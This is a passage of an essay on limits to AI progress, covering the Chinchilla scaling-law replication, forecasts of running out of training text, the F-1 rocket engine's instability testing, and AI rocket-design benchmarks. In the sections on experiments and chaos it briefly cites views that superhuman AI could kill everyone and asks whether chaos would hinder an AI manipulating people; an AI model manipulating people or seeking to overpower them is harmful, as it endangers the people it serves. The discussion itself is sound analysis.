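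The differences look tiny, but small differences in error can matter a lot. The same formula puts Gopher and Chinchilla less than 0.06 apart.

### What the replication changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula. They read the size, compute and error of 240 training runs from the position and colour of the dots on a chart in the original paper. Their best fit was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

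They found two causes for the difference. The 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the program that searched for the best constants stopped too early. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this and explained that the program had averaged the errors of the fit instead of summing them. The early stop also explains why the published uncertainty was so small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

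With the new constants, size and text are worth almost the same in the worked example, as one would expect if Chinchilla was already well balanced. The published constants had implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used 20, which is consistent with the replication and with the team's two other methods.

Chinchilla's main recommendation, to increase model size and training text together, has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found its guidance robust. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from the chart and found an uncertainty more than forty times the published one, but it also supports the recommendation.

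The example is uncertain because ten times the text would give Chinchilla 200 tokens per parameter, and Hoffmann's team had tested the law only up to about 100, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). The law also doesn't cover training on repeated text, because the team trained every model on less than one full pass through its text collection.

### How much compute can make up for

The Chinchilla law has nearly the same form as the production function used earlier for Lee's argument, with model size and training text as the two inputs. In the replication, α and β are close enough to treat as equal, which makes ρ about −0.36. Size and text are therefore complements, as Lee would expect, but weaker ones than when ρ was −1. With one input fixed, increasing the other could raise output at most about sevenfold, rather than twofold.

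By the 2024 constants, a model eight times Chinchilla's size, trained on eight times as much text, would match an infinitely large model trained only on Chinchilla's text. Training the finite model would take 64 times Chinchilla's compute, which developers would reach in three years if training compute grows fourfold a year. So unlimited compute, spent on size alone, can replace only about three years of ordinary growth in size and text together. In practice it replaces less, because the last part of the gain requires impractically large models.

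Epoch AI reached a similar result for a much larger collection of text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) fixed the text at 300 trillion tokens and found that bigger models could bring as much progress as about a hundredfold increase in compute would if model size and data grew together. After that, progress would level off.

This supports Lee, but only for predicting text. And D counts tokens, whether or not they contain anything new.

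### When public text would run out

Epoch AI's forecast of when text will run out has moved by several years. Its first analysis, in 2022, estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Epoch expected developers to use up that stock by 2024, though Lee, writing in 2023, reported the date as around 2026. The 2024 analysis put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and the median date at 2028, with an 80 per cent chance that the date would fall between 2026 and 2032.

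The 2024 estimate starts from Google's index of the web. Villalobos and colleagues assume about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and about four bytes to a token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion tokens. They then assume that between 10 and 40 per cent of this text is good enough to use, and that training on it repeatedly is equivalent to having three to five times as much. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition multiplies its value by four, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

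The amount of text used to train notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year. The largest disclosed collection, for Meta's Llama 3, contained 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, growing from 15 trillion to 300 trillion takes about three and a half years.

Text will run out sooner if developers overtrain their models, which means training them on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. A company that expects many users may overtrain a small model because it costs less to run than a large one. In an example from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, replacing a model of 30 billion parameters with one of 13.6 billion, given 2.84 times the recommended text, saves 28 per cent of the compute for training and use combined. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text would run out by 2027 if developers used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and by 2025 if they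 used a hundred times.

Epoch AI has since become fairly relaxed about the shortage. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, it still expected text to run short in about five years, but estimated that images and video could bring the effective stock to between 450 trillion and 23,000 trillion tokens. In 2025 it extrapolated trends in compute, power and data in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. According to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, the extrapolation showed that each possible bottleneck could probably be overcome.

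Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have already exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* reports and rejects both claims. Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because the developers of some of the largest models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, never disclosed how much text they used.

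### Filtering, rereading and writing more

The forecast moved from 2024 to 2028 mainly because researchers found they could get more use out of existing text. They had assumed that good training text was about half scraped web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. They then found that carefully filtered web pages alone could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Accounting for training on the same text more than once raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

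Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marion and colleagues (2023) filtered a large crawl of the web down to its best 10 per cent. Models trained on that 10 per cent did best, and adding the rest seemed to bring no benefit over repeating the best part. For these models, the other 90 per cent was like the 180 extra textbooks in Lee's example of the student with 200.

Training a model on the same text again helps less each time. Lee's first essay for Understanding AI cites a finding that a model can train on the same text up to four times with little loss. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), another study behind Epoch AI's forecast, estimated that unlimited repetition could make a collection as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size, at most. Villalobos and colleagues set their own upper limit at five times, because reaching fifteen would waste so much compute.

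Paying people to write more would be hopelessly expensive for general text. If ten million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, they would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as the largest public crawl of the web contains, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. (Hiring experts to write down what only they know is a different proposition, because there a small amount of text can be valuable.)

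Language models can produce large amounts of text at low cost. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model that learns from another model's output can lose the rarer parts of human writing, and after several rounds the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Several studies found that repeated training on model-written text brought shrinking gains or made models worse. Mixing in human text or using more varied material reduces the problem.

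Synthetic text works much better when something other than the model can check its quality. A developer can run programs against tests or proofs through a proof checker, then train the model on the attempts that pass. With reinforcement learning, the model can learn from its failures too. The supply of text then matters less than the supply of tasks with a reliable check. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that this approach had shown promise in areas including mathematics, programming and games, but that it was unclear whether the benefit would extend to ordinary language, where checking is harder.

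The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that their optimism about checkable tasks was justified, but leave the question about ordinary language open.

### Better methods or better text

Villalobos and colleagues also hoped models would learn to do more with less data. There is good evidence that training has become more efficient, but researchers disagree about why.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that this amount fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 6.3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the time it takes to train a model to the prediction error of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026 that time had fallen by a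 factor of 700, or again about 2.5 a year.

We can't tell from either number how much of the gain came from better training methods and how much from better text. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives most of the credit to the text, because he thinks much of what people count as algorithmic progress is really progress in collecting, cleaning and writing training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite him among those who think that a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back. They contrast this view with that of Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as giving the developer more data. If so, data need not become a bottleneck, because better methods would keep letting developers do more with the same data.

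The Chinchilla law helps show why this is hard to settle. Suppose we replace the text term with B/(qD)^β, where q is how much a model gets out of each token. Raising q from 1 to 10 lowers the error exactly as much as ten times the text would. q could rise this much because the training method extracts ten times as much from each token, or because the text has ten times as much in it to extract. The final error alone gives the same q in both cases.

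To separate the effect of the new method from that of the new text, someone has to train the old method on the new text and the new method on the old text. Say the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some target with the old text, and the new method needs 10 with the new text. If the old method needs only 12 units with the new text, then the text accounts for nearly all of the gain, and Millidge is right about it. If it still needs 90, the method accounts for nearly all of the gain. The answer could also vary with model size, so an experiment on small models might mislead.

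Cunningham and colleagues also cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), but on a different bottleneck, a shortage of training compute. If algorithms improve only while training runs keep growing, software can't easily replace hardware. That would matter a great deal for automated AI research, but it wouldn't show whether past gains came from text or method.

Some of the gains seem to come from better text. The filtering experiments got better models by changing the text, and Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which better text changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters. It is still unclear how much of the total gain better text explains, and Villalobos and colleagues say they don't know what fraction of the gains comes from using less data.

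The answer matters because better methods should carry over to new subjects more easily than better text. A method that learns more from each example should also help with hospital records or factory measurements, as Forethought expects. Cleaner web text helps with the subjects the web covers, and someone has to repeat the cleaning for each new subject. Improving the data may also stop helping once the data are as good as the best human work.

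### Knowledge that the text leaves out

Lee suspected that the shortage of text might prove illusory, and so far he has been mostly right, at least about quantity. The better sample efficiency he was counting on may have helped, but much of the relief came from filtering out bad text and training on good text more than once.

Private writing is plentiful, but using it would not delay the shortage of text for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding these to the public web would bring the total to some 3,000 trillion, but demand grows so fast that this would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also expect this text to be worse than the web's. A few thousand pages of a manufacturer's test records might teach a model more that it can't learn elsewhere than these posts and messages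 would, yet they would barely change a forecast that counts tokens.

The Chinchilla law is of little use for judging such records, because E includes error from facts missing from the training text. Hayek's shipper knows which steamer is sailing half empty tonight. If he names it in a message, and nothing earlier in the message gives the name away, any model trained on other people's writing can only guess it. The resulting error is part of E, as is the error from a writer's free choice between two synonyms, and neither a larger model nor more text of the same kind reduces it. A model could reach E exactly, and so predict human writing as well as possible, without being able to do better than guess the steamer's name.

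A perfect predictor of text would still know an enormous amount. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, for instance, it would help to work out how the experiment ended, and the earlier sections sometimes contain enough information to do that. When they don't, someone has to look at the experiment. Although Villalobos and colleagues are optimistic about the text shortage, they also expect that AI will probably have to learn from the real world at some point, through its users, its own observations or experiments, to surpass what people know about it.

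## The F-1 rocket engine: what 2,000 test firings taught

Rocket designers worked out some facts about space travel decades before anyone could test them, but learned others only by destroying engines in tests. The F-1, which powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, depended on both kinds of knowledge. Its engineers left unusually full records, so we can ask which of their questions better reasoning might have answered and which required test firings.

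### What theory settled in advance

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how much speed it gains:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the gain in speed, u is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks, m₁ is its mass with empty ones, and ln is the natural logarithm.

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7,800 metres per second. At high altitude, the F-1's kerosene and oxygen gave an effective exhaust speed of about 3,000 metres per second. Dividing one by the other gives 2.6, so m₀/m₁ has to be e^2.6, or 13.5. Of every 100 tonnes on the launch pad, only 7.4 can be tanks, engines and cargo. Hydrogen and oxygen, with an exhaust speed of about 4,200, would leave 15.6 tonnes. A fuel with an exhaust speed of 1,500 would leave about half a tonne, which is too little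 even for the tanks. (A real launch takes more propellant, because gravity and air slow the rocket down, and designers make up for this by dropping empty stages on the way.)

Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen, unlike gunpowder, could take a rocket into space. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), he did so 41 years before any rocket got there. Epoch AI cites this and Arthur C. Clarke's early proposal for communications satellites as evidence that reasoning can run decades ahead of experiment. It admits that it picked successes and that a full list of such predictions might look much worse. It claims only that people can find a plausible route to a technology in advance, not that they can tell when anyone will complete it.

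Even so, Tsiolkovsky's result is a problem for the view that engineering knowledge always comes from trial and error, because he needed only the laws of motion and facts about fuels that chemists had measured for other purposes. Theory can also set a limit on an engine's performance. Engineers measure performance as specific impulse, the number of seconds for which a kilogram of propellant can provide a thrust equal to its own weight. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, report a calculated limit of about 287 seconds for the finished F-1, which achieved 265.4 at sea level.

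But Tsiolkovsky's equation takes the exhaust speed as given. It is no help in building an engine that produces exhaust at that speed without destroying itself.

### An engine that shook itself apart

The F-1 began in 1955, when US Air Force engineers wondered how large an engine with a single combustion chamber could be. They picked the largest thrust anyone could imagine and had the manufacturer Rocketdyne design for it (McCutcheon, 2021, *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*). The final version produced about 690 tonnes of thrust and burned 2.6 tonnes of propellant a second. Its chamber pressure was more than twice the highest anyone had achieved when Rocketdyne set the target.

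Kerosene and liquid oxygen entered the chamber through the injector, a metal plate a metre across with holes that made the jets collide and break into droplets, which then evaporated, mixed and burned. Combustion instability starts when a small rise in pressure makes the propellants burn slightly faster in one place, which raises the pressure again. If this happens in time with the sound waves in the chamber, each pass adds energy to the wave, like a well-timed push on a swing. In the F-1 the wave usually travelled around the chamber about 500 times a second, and with one early injector the pressure swings reached four times the average pressure. Sonny Morea, who managed the F-1 programme, told NASA that an instability would burn through the chamber in milliseconds.

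Engineers understood parts of this process, but to predict the whole, they would have had to calculate sprays, evaporation, turbulence, chemistry and sound together, which interact at very different scales of size and time.

Between January 1959 and May 1960, Rocketdyne ran 44 tests of full-scale injectors on cheap, heavy hardware, and instability arose spontaneously in 20 of them. The designers had based these injectors on the E-1, an engine less than a third as powerful. They had stopped the E-1's instability with a ring around the edge of the injector. The same fix later worked on an F-1 injector that also had dividers on its face, but it reduced performance too much.

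Designs borrowed from another engine, the H-1, looked more promising. Then on 28 June 1962 an instability blew both fuel lines off an F-1, and the fire destroyed the engine. Ten more instabilities followed, and two of them also destroyed the engines being tested. NASA had no other engine that could get people to the Moon. In October it started Project First, which ran until September 1966 and carried out about 2,000 of the F-1 programme's roughly 3,200 full-scale tests.

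### What the engineers changed

Project First tested 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 layouts of baffles, copper dividers that split the face of the injector into compartments. Choosing among them took surprisingly few firings. Oefelein and Yang list 32 combinations of pattern and baffle. The engineers fired 20 of these five times or fewer, and one of them 1,307 times. About 90 per cent of the tests went on refining two closely related patterns with baffles that formed 13 compartments, rather than on trying one design after another.

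Enlarging the fuel holes brought the first real improvement. The fuel then entered more slowly and in larger droplets, which took longer to evaporate, so the burning moved away from the injector face. Researchers at Princeton had already found, in a small motor, that burning close to the face could sustain a spinning wave. Next the engineers changed the angle of the fuel jets so that they collided further downstream than the oxygen jets did. Together with a slower fuel jet, this cut an injector's average recovery time after a disturbance from 183 milliseconds to 27. Later they turned the oxygen jets beside the baffles away from the baffles, and recovery times fell from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13.

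Some of these fixes caused new problems. With larger fuel holes, the pressure surged at irregular intervals. The engineers traced the surges mainly to the fuel sprayed along the chamber wall to cool it, and cut its share from 10.9 to 4.6 per cent of all the fuel. Changes to the oxygen jets caused a weaker oscillation called buzz, which the engineers reduced but never fully explained.

No injector without baffles recovered from a severe disturbance. Yet almost thirty years later, Oefelein and Yang could offer only hypotheses about how the baffles worked. Engineers had learned from full-scale tests how to build a stable engine before anyone had a complete theory of why it was stable.

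### Setting off bombs in a running engine

Engineers learn very slowly if they wait for instability to appear by itself. If a fault arises in 2 per cent of firings, the chance of n clean firings in a row is 0.98^n, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 149. An engineer who wants to be 95 per cent sure that the fault arises in under 2 per cent of firings therefore needs about 149 clean firings in a row, and has to start again after any important change to the design. Even a 2 per cent fault rate would have been too high for the Saturn V, because it had five F-1s and almost one launch in ten would have had the fault.

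So the engineers caused the disturbance themselves by setting off less than a gram of explosive powder in the chamber, usually within a second of the engine reaching full thrust. The explosion created a pressure disturbance about as large as the average chamber pressure, and instruments recorded how long the pressure took to settle.

An ordinary firing showed only whether the engine had stayed stable, and a fairly good engine nearly always did. With a bomb, every firing also gave a recovery time, so a few firings could be enough to compare two designs. In one comparison, five firings of an injector gave an average of 165 milliseconds. The engineers then left a wider gap between the outermost jets and the chamber wall, and three firings gave an average of 7. (They rejected the change anyway, because it cost too much performance.)

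The bombs also exposed weaknesses that did not appear in ordinary running. The injector design the engineers chose in June 1963 ran for 11,040 seconds without a spontaneous instability, slightly longer than the combined running time of all 65 F-1s that later flew, if each burned for 165 seconds. But the design did not recover consistently from a bomb. The engineers kept changing it until the flight version recovered within the limit of 45 milliseconds.

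By a rough calculation, setting off a bomb in the engine can greatly reduce the number of test firings needed. If engineers know that a disturbance as strong as the bomb's arises naturally in at most one firing in ten, they can show that the fault occurs in at most 2 per cent of firings by showing that the engine recovers from at least 80 per cent of such disturbances. Fourteen recoveries in a row are enough for 95 per cent confidence, because 0.8^14 is 0.044. Without the bomb, engineers would need 149 firings in a row without the fault to reach the same confidence.

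The saving depends on the one-in-ten figure and on a bomb acting like a natural disturbance, and the engineers would need measurements to support both assumptions. How they disturb the engine may matter too. Rocketdyne compared three techniques for rating stability in a study for the Air Force. Morea remembered the F-1 bombs being in the centre of the engine, but Oefelein and Yang describe them as side-mounted.

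### Six ways to need fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect it to need far fewer experiments than people do. They make the case in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book on the subject. They accept that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a vehicle ten times faster still leaves the hour in the shop. But they list six ways thinking can reduce the wait, and the F-1 engineers used all six to some extent.

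| Way to reduce the wait | What the F-1 engineers did | What still needed a test stand |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing observations | Took the idea of burning in small pockets from an earlier engine | Finding hole sizes and angles that worked in the F-1 |
| Find a quicker test that is just as reliable | Set off bombs | Every bomb test |
| Run many quick but less reliable tests | Used water flows, smaller engines and a chamber with transparent walls | Confirming the results at full size |
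| Run complicated tests and untangle the results | Measured pressure waves, recovery time and efficiency in the same firing | The firings, though perhaps fewer of them |
| Build devices that speed up testing | Fitted a sensor that stopped a rough-running engine early, usually with little damage | Trying out each modified injector |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | Added baffles to weaken a wave whatever had started it | Checking that the baffles worked and survived the heat |

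The best evidence for the first way comes from a different engine. The M-1 was designed to burn hydrogen and produce about as much thrust as the F-1. Dankhoff, Johnsen and colleagues (1968), in *M-1 Injector Development*, explain that its designers wanted to avoid "cut and try" development, which had taken as many as 100 full-scale injector designs in some programmes. The designers took rules for stable burning from two smaller hydrogen engines, the RL-10 and the J-2, then checked their choices in 66 runs at one hundredth of full thrust. The small test injector had 51 of the planned fuel-and-oxygen nozzles, and the full-scale one had 3,248. At its rated conditions, the full-scale injector was completely stable and met its efficiency target. The team could make it unstable only by feeding it hydrogen far colder than normal.

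The M-1 suggests that not every big engine needs thousands of firings, but its designers relied on tests that other engineers had already done, and the J-2 had already gone through instabilities. They also added baffles as a precaution, because they knew of no precise rule for predicting stability at a larger size. Dankhoff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could guarantee stability before the full-scale firing. Good reasoning saved the M-1 team a great deal of testing because others had already gathered most of the relevant knowledge, whereas F-1 engineers in 1959 had much less to work from.

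A better reasoner might have saved the most through the fourth way, complicated tests. If seven design changes have independent effects that add up, a statistician can estimate all seven from eight well-chosen firings. But the effect of a change to the F-1 often depended on the rest of the design. A larger pressure drop on the fuel side shortened the average recovery time from 108 milliseconds to 40 in injectors with large fuel holes, but an injector with small holes failed both its bomb tests despite a similar change. Results also varied a lot between firings. One injector took from 10 to 530 milliseconds to recover from the same size of charge. Any experimenter would have needed to repeat firings, though quite possibly not 1,307 times for one combination.

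The baffles illustrate what Bostrom meant when he told Lee that a smarter designer would choose something robust to uncertainty. As one would expect of a safety margin, they also reduced performance. The fuel that cooled them helped lower specific impulse from 261 seconds to 252 in the 1963 designs. Soviet engineers took a more radical approach, using several combustion chambers or clusters of engines to avoid the problems of very large engines, according to a book review on the website Fourmilab. A smarter designer might also have avoided such a large chamber, and with it many of the 2,000 firings.

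The list works less well when nobody knows what to test for. A fault in the oxygen pump made several F-1s explode on the stand, and the fires destroyed the broken parts. In November 1963 one engine failed without catching fire, and engineers found that a vane had broken off inside the pump. Rocketdyne had scaled the part up from an earlier design, and the larger version bore much heavier loads. Better structural analysis might have predicted the failure, but only if someone had thought to analyse that vane.

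Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the wait can shrink. Two thousand firings of 165 seconds each would take less than four days. Project First must have spent most of its four years making, installing and inspecting injectors and deciding what to change next. Faster thinking would shorten the decisions and might lead to quicker ways to make the hardware. The F-1's designers needed a lot of real-world data, but gathering it did not necessarily have to take four years.

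### Systems that no intelligence can predict

Some questions may also be impossible to answer in advance, however much thinking is done. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this from chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. Quantum mechanics also limits how precise any instrument can be. Weather is chaotic, and forecasts of it do worse than historical averages after about ten days.

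This argument is weaker for rocket engines than it might seem. The turbulence in a combustion chamber is chaotic, so nobody could predict the path of every droplet, but the engineers only needed to know whether a disturbance would die away within 45 milliseconds. Heninger and Johnson accept that one can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion without being able to predict its details, much as one can know a region's climate without knowing next month's weather.

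They describe some harder cases, including systems that can settle into quite different behaviour depending on how they start. An F-1 chamber was a little like this, since it could burn steadily for minutes and then oscillate violently after a sharp knock. One injector took anywhere from 10 to 530 milliseconds to recover. Even a perfect simulator might have been able to give only probabilities for it, though these would still have been very useful. The engineers changed the design until it reliably damped disturbances, so they no longer had to predict when one would come.

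Chaos matters more when a planner can't redesign the system. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the human brain probably makes some important behaviour unpredictable. If so, it would be harder for an AI to manipulate people precisely over a long period.

### What became of the F-1's test data

By the early 1990s the F-1's test results were scattered across a log from the test site, sixteen Rocketdyne reports, weekly status reports and meeting minutes. Oefelein and Yang combined them in one database, partly to preserve the experience. The database lists each injector's holes, angles and baffles, along with the available test results. They published it in full as an appendix to a separate technical report.

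Much else is public. NASA's archive lists the handbook *Liquid propellant rocket combustion instability* (Harrje, 1972) for public distribution. *Remembering the Giants* (Fisher and Rahman, 2009) collects lectures that veterans of Apollo engine development gave in 2006. The knowledge had to come from physical testing, but it is now in records that the holders have largely chosen to share and that an AI could read in minutes.

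An AI searching the archive would still find gaps. Late in the programme, the engineers varied the size of the holes across the injector plate to spread the propellants more evenly. Oefelein and Yang found little data that would separate the effect of this change from the effects of others. An AI can't recover a comparison that nobody made, although it might work out which firing would fill the gap.

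US export rules restrict more specific and more recent knowledge. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data on rockets and their engines, which is the information needed to design, build, test or repair them. A company generally needs government authorisation to share such data with foreigners, even a foreign employee at its American office. The rules exempt general scientific and engineering principles and information already public.

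Anyone may therefore teach Tsiolkovsky's equation or circulate Oefelein and Yang's article. The public, including foreign nationals, can also read *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (Murphy, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), an engine-test standard prepared for the US Space Force. An American AI company could buy access to a current engine's unpublished test log from the manufacturer, but would presumably have to stop its model from passing the data on to foreign users.

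### How far simulation replaces firing

Engineers have wanted to replace such testing with calculation for decades. *JANNAF liquid rocket combustion instability panel research recommendations* describes a panel of American experts, formed in 1988, that looked for models able to predict stability accurately whatever the engine's shape. *LOX/hydrocarbon rocket engine analytical design methodology development and validation* describes a programme, run from 1988 to 1991, in which engineers combined existing models into a design method and used it to design an engine that burned the same propellants as the F-1. They then put the engine through an extensive series of firings to find out whether the method worked.

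Models have made wrong predictions about much simpler hardware than the F-1. In *Measurement and analysis of an unstable model rocket combustor*, Sisco studied a laboratory chamber with a single injector at Purdue University. At one chamber length, a simple acoustic model predicted that the injector and chamber would resonate best at the chamber's second natural frequency, but combustion became unstable at the first. NASA engineers also encountered instabilities while developing the J-2X engine's gas generator, the small burner that drives its pumps. An abstract in *Sample records for frequency combustion instability* dates their analysis to 2011. These results are too old to show what the best simulations can do in 2026.

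Current testing rules are better evidence of how far engineers trust simulation. The 2023 standard by Murphy and colleagues treats modelling as part of deciding how many tests an engine needs, and sets requirements for firing complete engines in development, qualification and acceptance. According to Mobility Engineering's summary of an engine-test standard, published under the same title, analysis can sometimes replace a test, but engineers use test data to check and adjust the analysis. NASA's methods for judging combustion stability also still use data from firings. *Techniques for Liquid Rocket Combustion Spontaneous Stability and Rough Combustion Assessments* applies them to tests of three pieces of hardware, including the F-1's gas generator.

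How much testing a simulation saves depends on how small a design change it can assess. If Rocketdyne had had a simulation in 1962 that could pick the pattern of holes and the layout of baffles, but nothing more detailed, it would have saved about 200 of Project First's 2,000 firings, because Rocketdyne used the rest to refine that choice. To save most of the others, the simulation would have had to predict the effect of small changes, such as turning the oxygen jets beside the baffles by another eight degrees.

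## AI systems that design rockets

Designers of hobby rockets can try thousands of changes in a simulator without lighting an engine, which the F-1's engineers could not do. Researchers have used hobby rockets to measure how well AI designs hardware when each attempt costs almost nothing, and have launched some of the rockets it designed. The Dubai company LEAP 71 has also fired liquid-fuel engines designed by its software, which is very different from a language model.

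### RocketBench: designing in a simulator

In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) used a test called RocketBench to give language models two design tasks for hobby rockets with solid-fuel motors. The model receives the wind conditions, lists of materials and commercial motors, and the code that will score its design. It picks a motor and specifies the body, nose, fins, tail, parachutes and launch angle. An existing flight simulator, RocketPy, calculates the rocket's path, and an added routine checks whether the rocket would break.

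The target height in the altitude task is 3,048 metres (10,000 feet), as in one category of the Spaceport America Cup, a student competition. Accuracy in height is worth 50 points out of 100. Low cost and a gentle landing are worth 15 each, and staying intact and landing near the launch site are worth 10 each. A rocket that stops 5 per cent short of the target, costs $600, and lands in one piece 457 metres away at 5 metres a second would score 80.5. That is 47.5 points for height, 6 for cost, 12 for the gentle landing, 10 for staying intact and 5 for distance. The best design in the study scored about the same.

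In the landing task, the rocket has to come down at a point 5.65 kilometres from the launch site. Accuracy is worth 75 points, staying intact 15, and cost and a gentle landing 5 each. (The paper's own formula gives only 5 points for staying intact, but then nobody could have scored above 90.)

Simonds compared the models with one person who had several years' experience in university rocket competitions. The person had ten attempts at each task, with the same tools and feedback as the models.

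| Designer | Altitude: first designs | Altitude: best | Landing: first designs | Landing: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 44.27 | 76.57 | 46 | 91.60 |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.14 | 75.73 | 28.54 | about 69 |
| o1 | 60.57 | about 69 | 31.21 | 71.78 |
| Small model trained in the simulator | 19 | 79.98 | 2 | 95.6 |

The first-design scores are averages over ten separate runs for Claude 3.7 and o1, and averages at the start of training for the small model.

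On altitude, the general models started well ahead of the expert, presumably because their training data included a lot about rockets. But he learned more from each simulated flight and reached his best score by the fifth attempt. Claude came within a point of him and then stopped improving, even with 30 attempts. On landing, he beat every general model by almost 20 points. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

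Simonds concludes that the models learned from feedback, because they scored higher with it than the best of ten independent designs did. On altitude, for example, Claude scored 74.79 within ten attempts with feedback, compared with 69.69 for the best of ten without it. The comparison slightly favors feedback, because 74.79 is the best of three runs, which gave the model three times as many chances.

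### What reinforcement learning added

Simonds then used reinforcement learning in the simulator to train Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Chinchilla. The method needs no examples of good rockets, because it compares the scores of the model's own answers to the same prompt. If four designs score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, their average is 0.4, so training makes the last design more likely and the others less likely.

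The small model's average score rose from 19 to 76 on altitude in 50 rounds of training, and from 2 to about 94 on landing in 84 rounds. By the end, its typical design was about as good as the expert's best. The model's best landing was 12 metres from the target.

The model needed roughly 3,000 simulated flights to surpass the expert, who had reached his best in about five. At one real launch a day, that many flights would take more than eight years. As with AlphaZero, needing so many attempts didn't matter because each one was so quick to run.

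They took little effort because other people had already done the physical work. The motors were commercial products with published thrust and burn times, so the model never had to design the part that gave the F-1's engineers the most trouble. RocketPy's predictions of maximum height had also come within 2 per cent of the measured height in several real flights. In terms of Lee's argument, RocketBench shows that more computing power helped the model use knowledge that people had already put into the simulator and the motor list.

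The 12-metre landing also depends on the simulator's wind, which Simonds gave the model in advance. A rocket descending from 3,000 metres at 5 metres a second takes ten minutes to land, so if the wind is 1 metre a second stronger than expected throughout, the rocket lands 600 metres further downwind. No designer could reliably land a real rocket within 12 metres of a target with only a parachute and a forecast.

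A single expert with ten attempts is a weak standard for human ability, as Simonds acknowledges, and a professional team might beat both the expert and the model. The model was also tested on the same two tasks it trained on, so it may have learned two good answers rather than how to design rockets. A different target height in different wind would be a better test.

### RocketSmith: four rockets that flew

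*Rocketsmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system whose rockets people built and launched. The Carnegie Mellon University team learned from RocketBench that language models are poor at adjusting numbers in response to simulation results. So in RocketSmith the language model plans the work and writes the instructions, and ordinary engineering programs do the calculations. OpenRocket simulates the flight, build123d turns a script into exact three-dimensional models of the parts, and PrusaSlicer estimates how much each part will weigh when 3D-printed. The language model then enters these weights into OpenRocket and checks the design again.

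The weights matter because they determine whether the rocket flies straight. Its centre of gravity has to be ahead of its centre of pressure, the point where the sideways forces of the air balance. Rocket builders measure the margin in body diameters:

stability = (x_CP − x_CG)/d

Here x_CP and x_CG are the distances of the two centres from the tip of the nose, and d is the diameter. A rocket with too little stability may tumble, and one with too much turns into the wind. Pak and colleagues recommend a stability between 1 and 1.25. Their first rocket was 101.6 millimetres wide and had a stability of 1.26, so its centre of pressure was 128 millimetres behind its centre of gravity. The stability of the others ranged from 1.27 to 1.63.

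All four rockets took off stably on 3 May 2026. Two carried altimeters. OpenRocket had predicted that these would reach 338.8 and 570.1 metres, but they reached 276 and 479. The simulation had therefore overestimated their heights by 23 and 19 per cent. It did worse on maximum acceleration, predicting 48.4 metres per second squared for the first rocket, where the altimeter data gave 26.9. (An altimeter is a crude instrument for this, because it has to infer acceleration from changes in height.)

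Pak and colleagues say the heights establish consistency between simulation and experiment, but that claim seems too strong. A RocketBench design that fell short of its target by as much would lose eight or nine points, more than twice the small model's lead over the human expert. RocketSmith used a different simulator, and rough printed surfaces may have added drag, but a design that looks better than another in simulation can still perform worse when launched.

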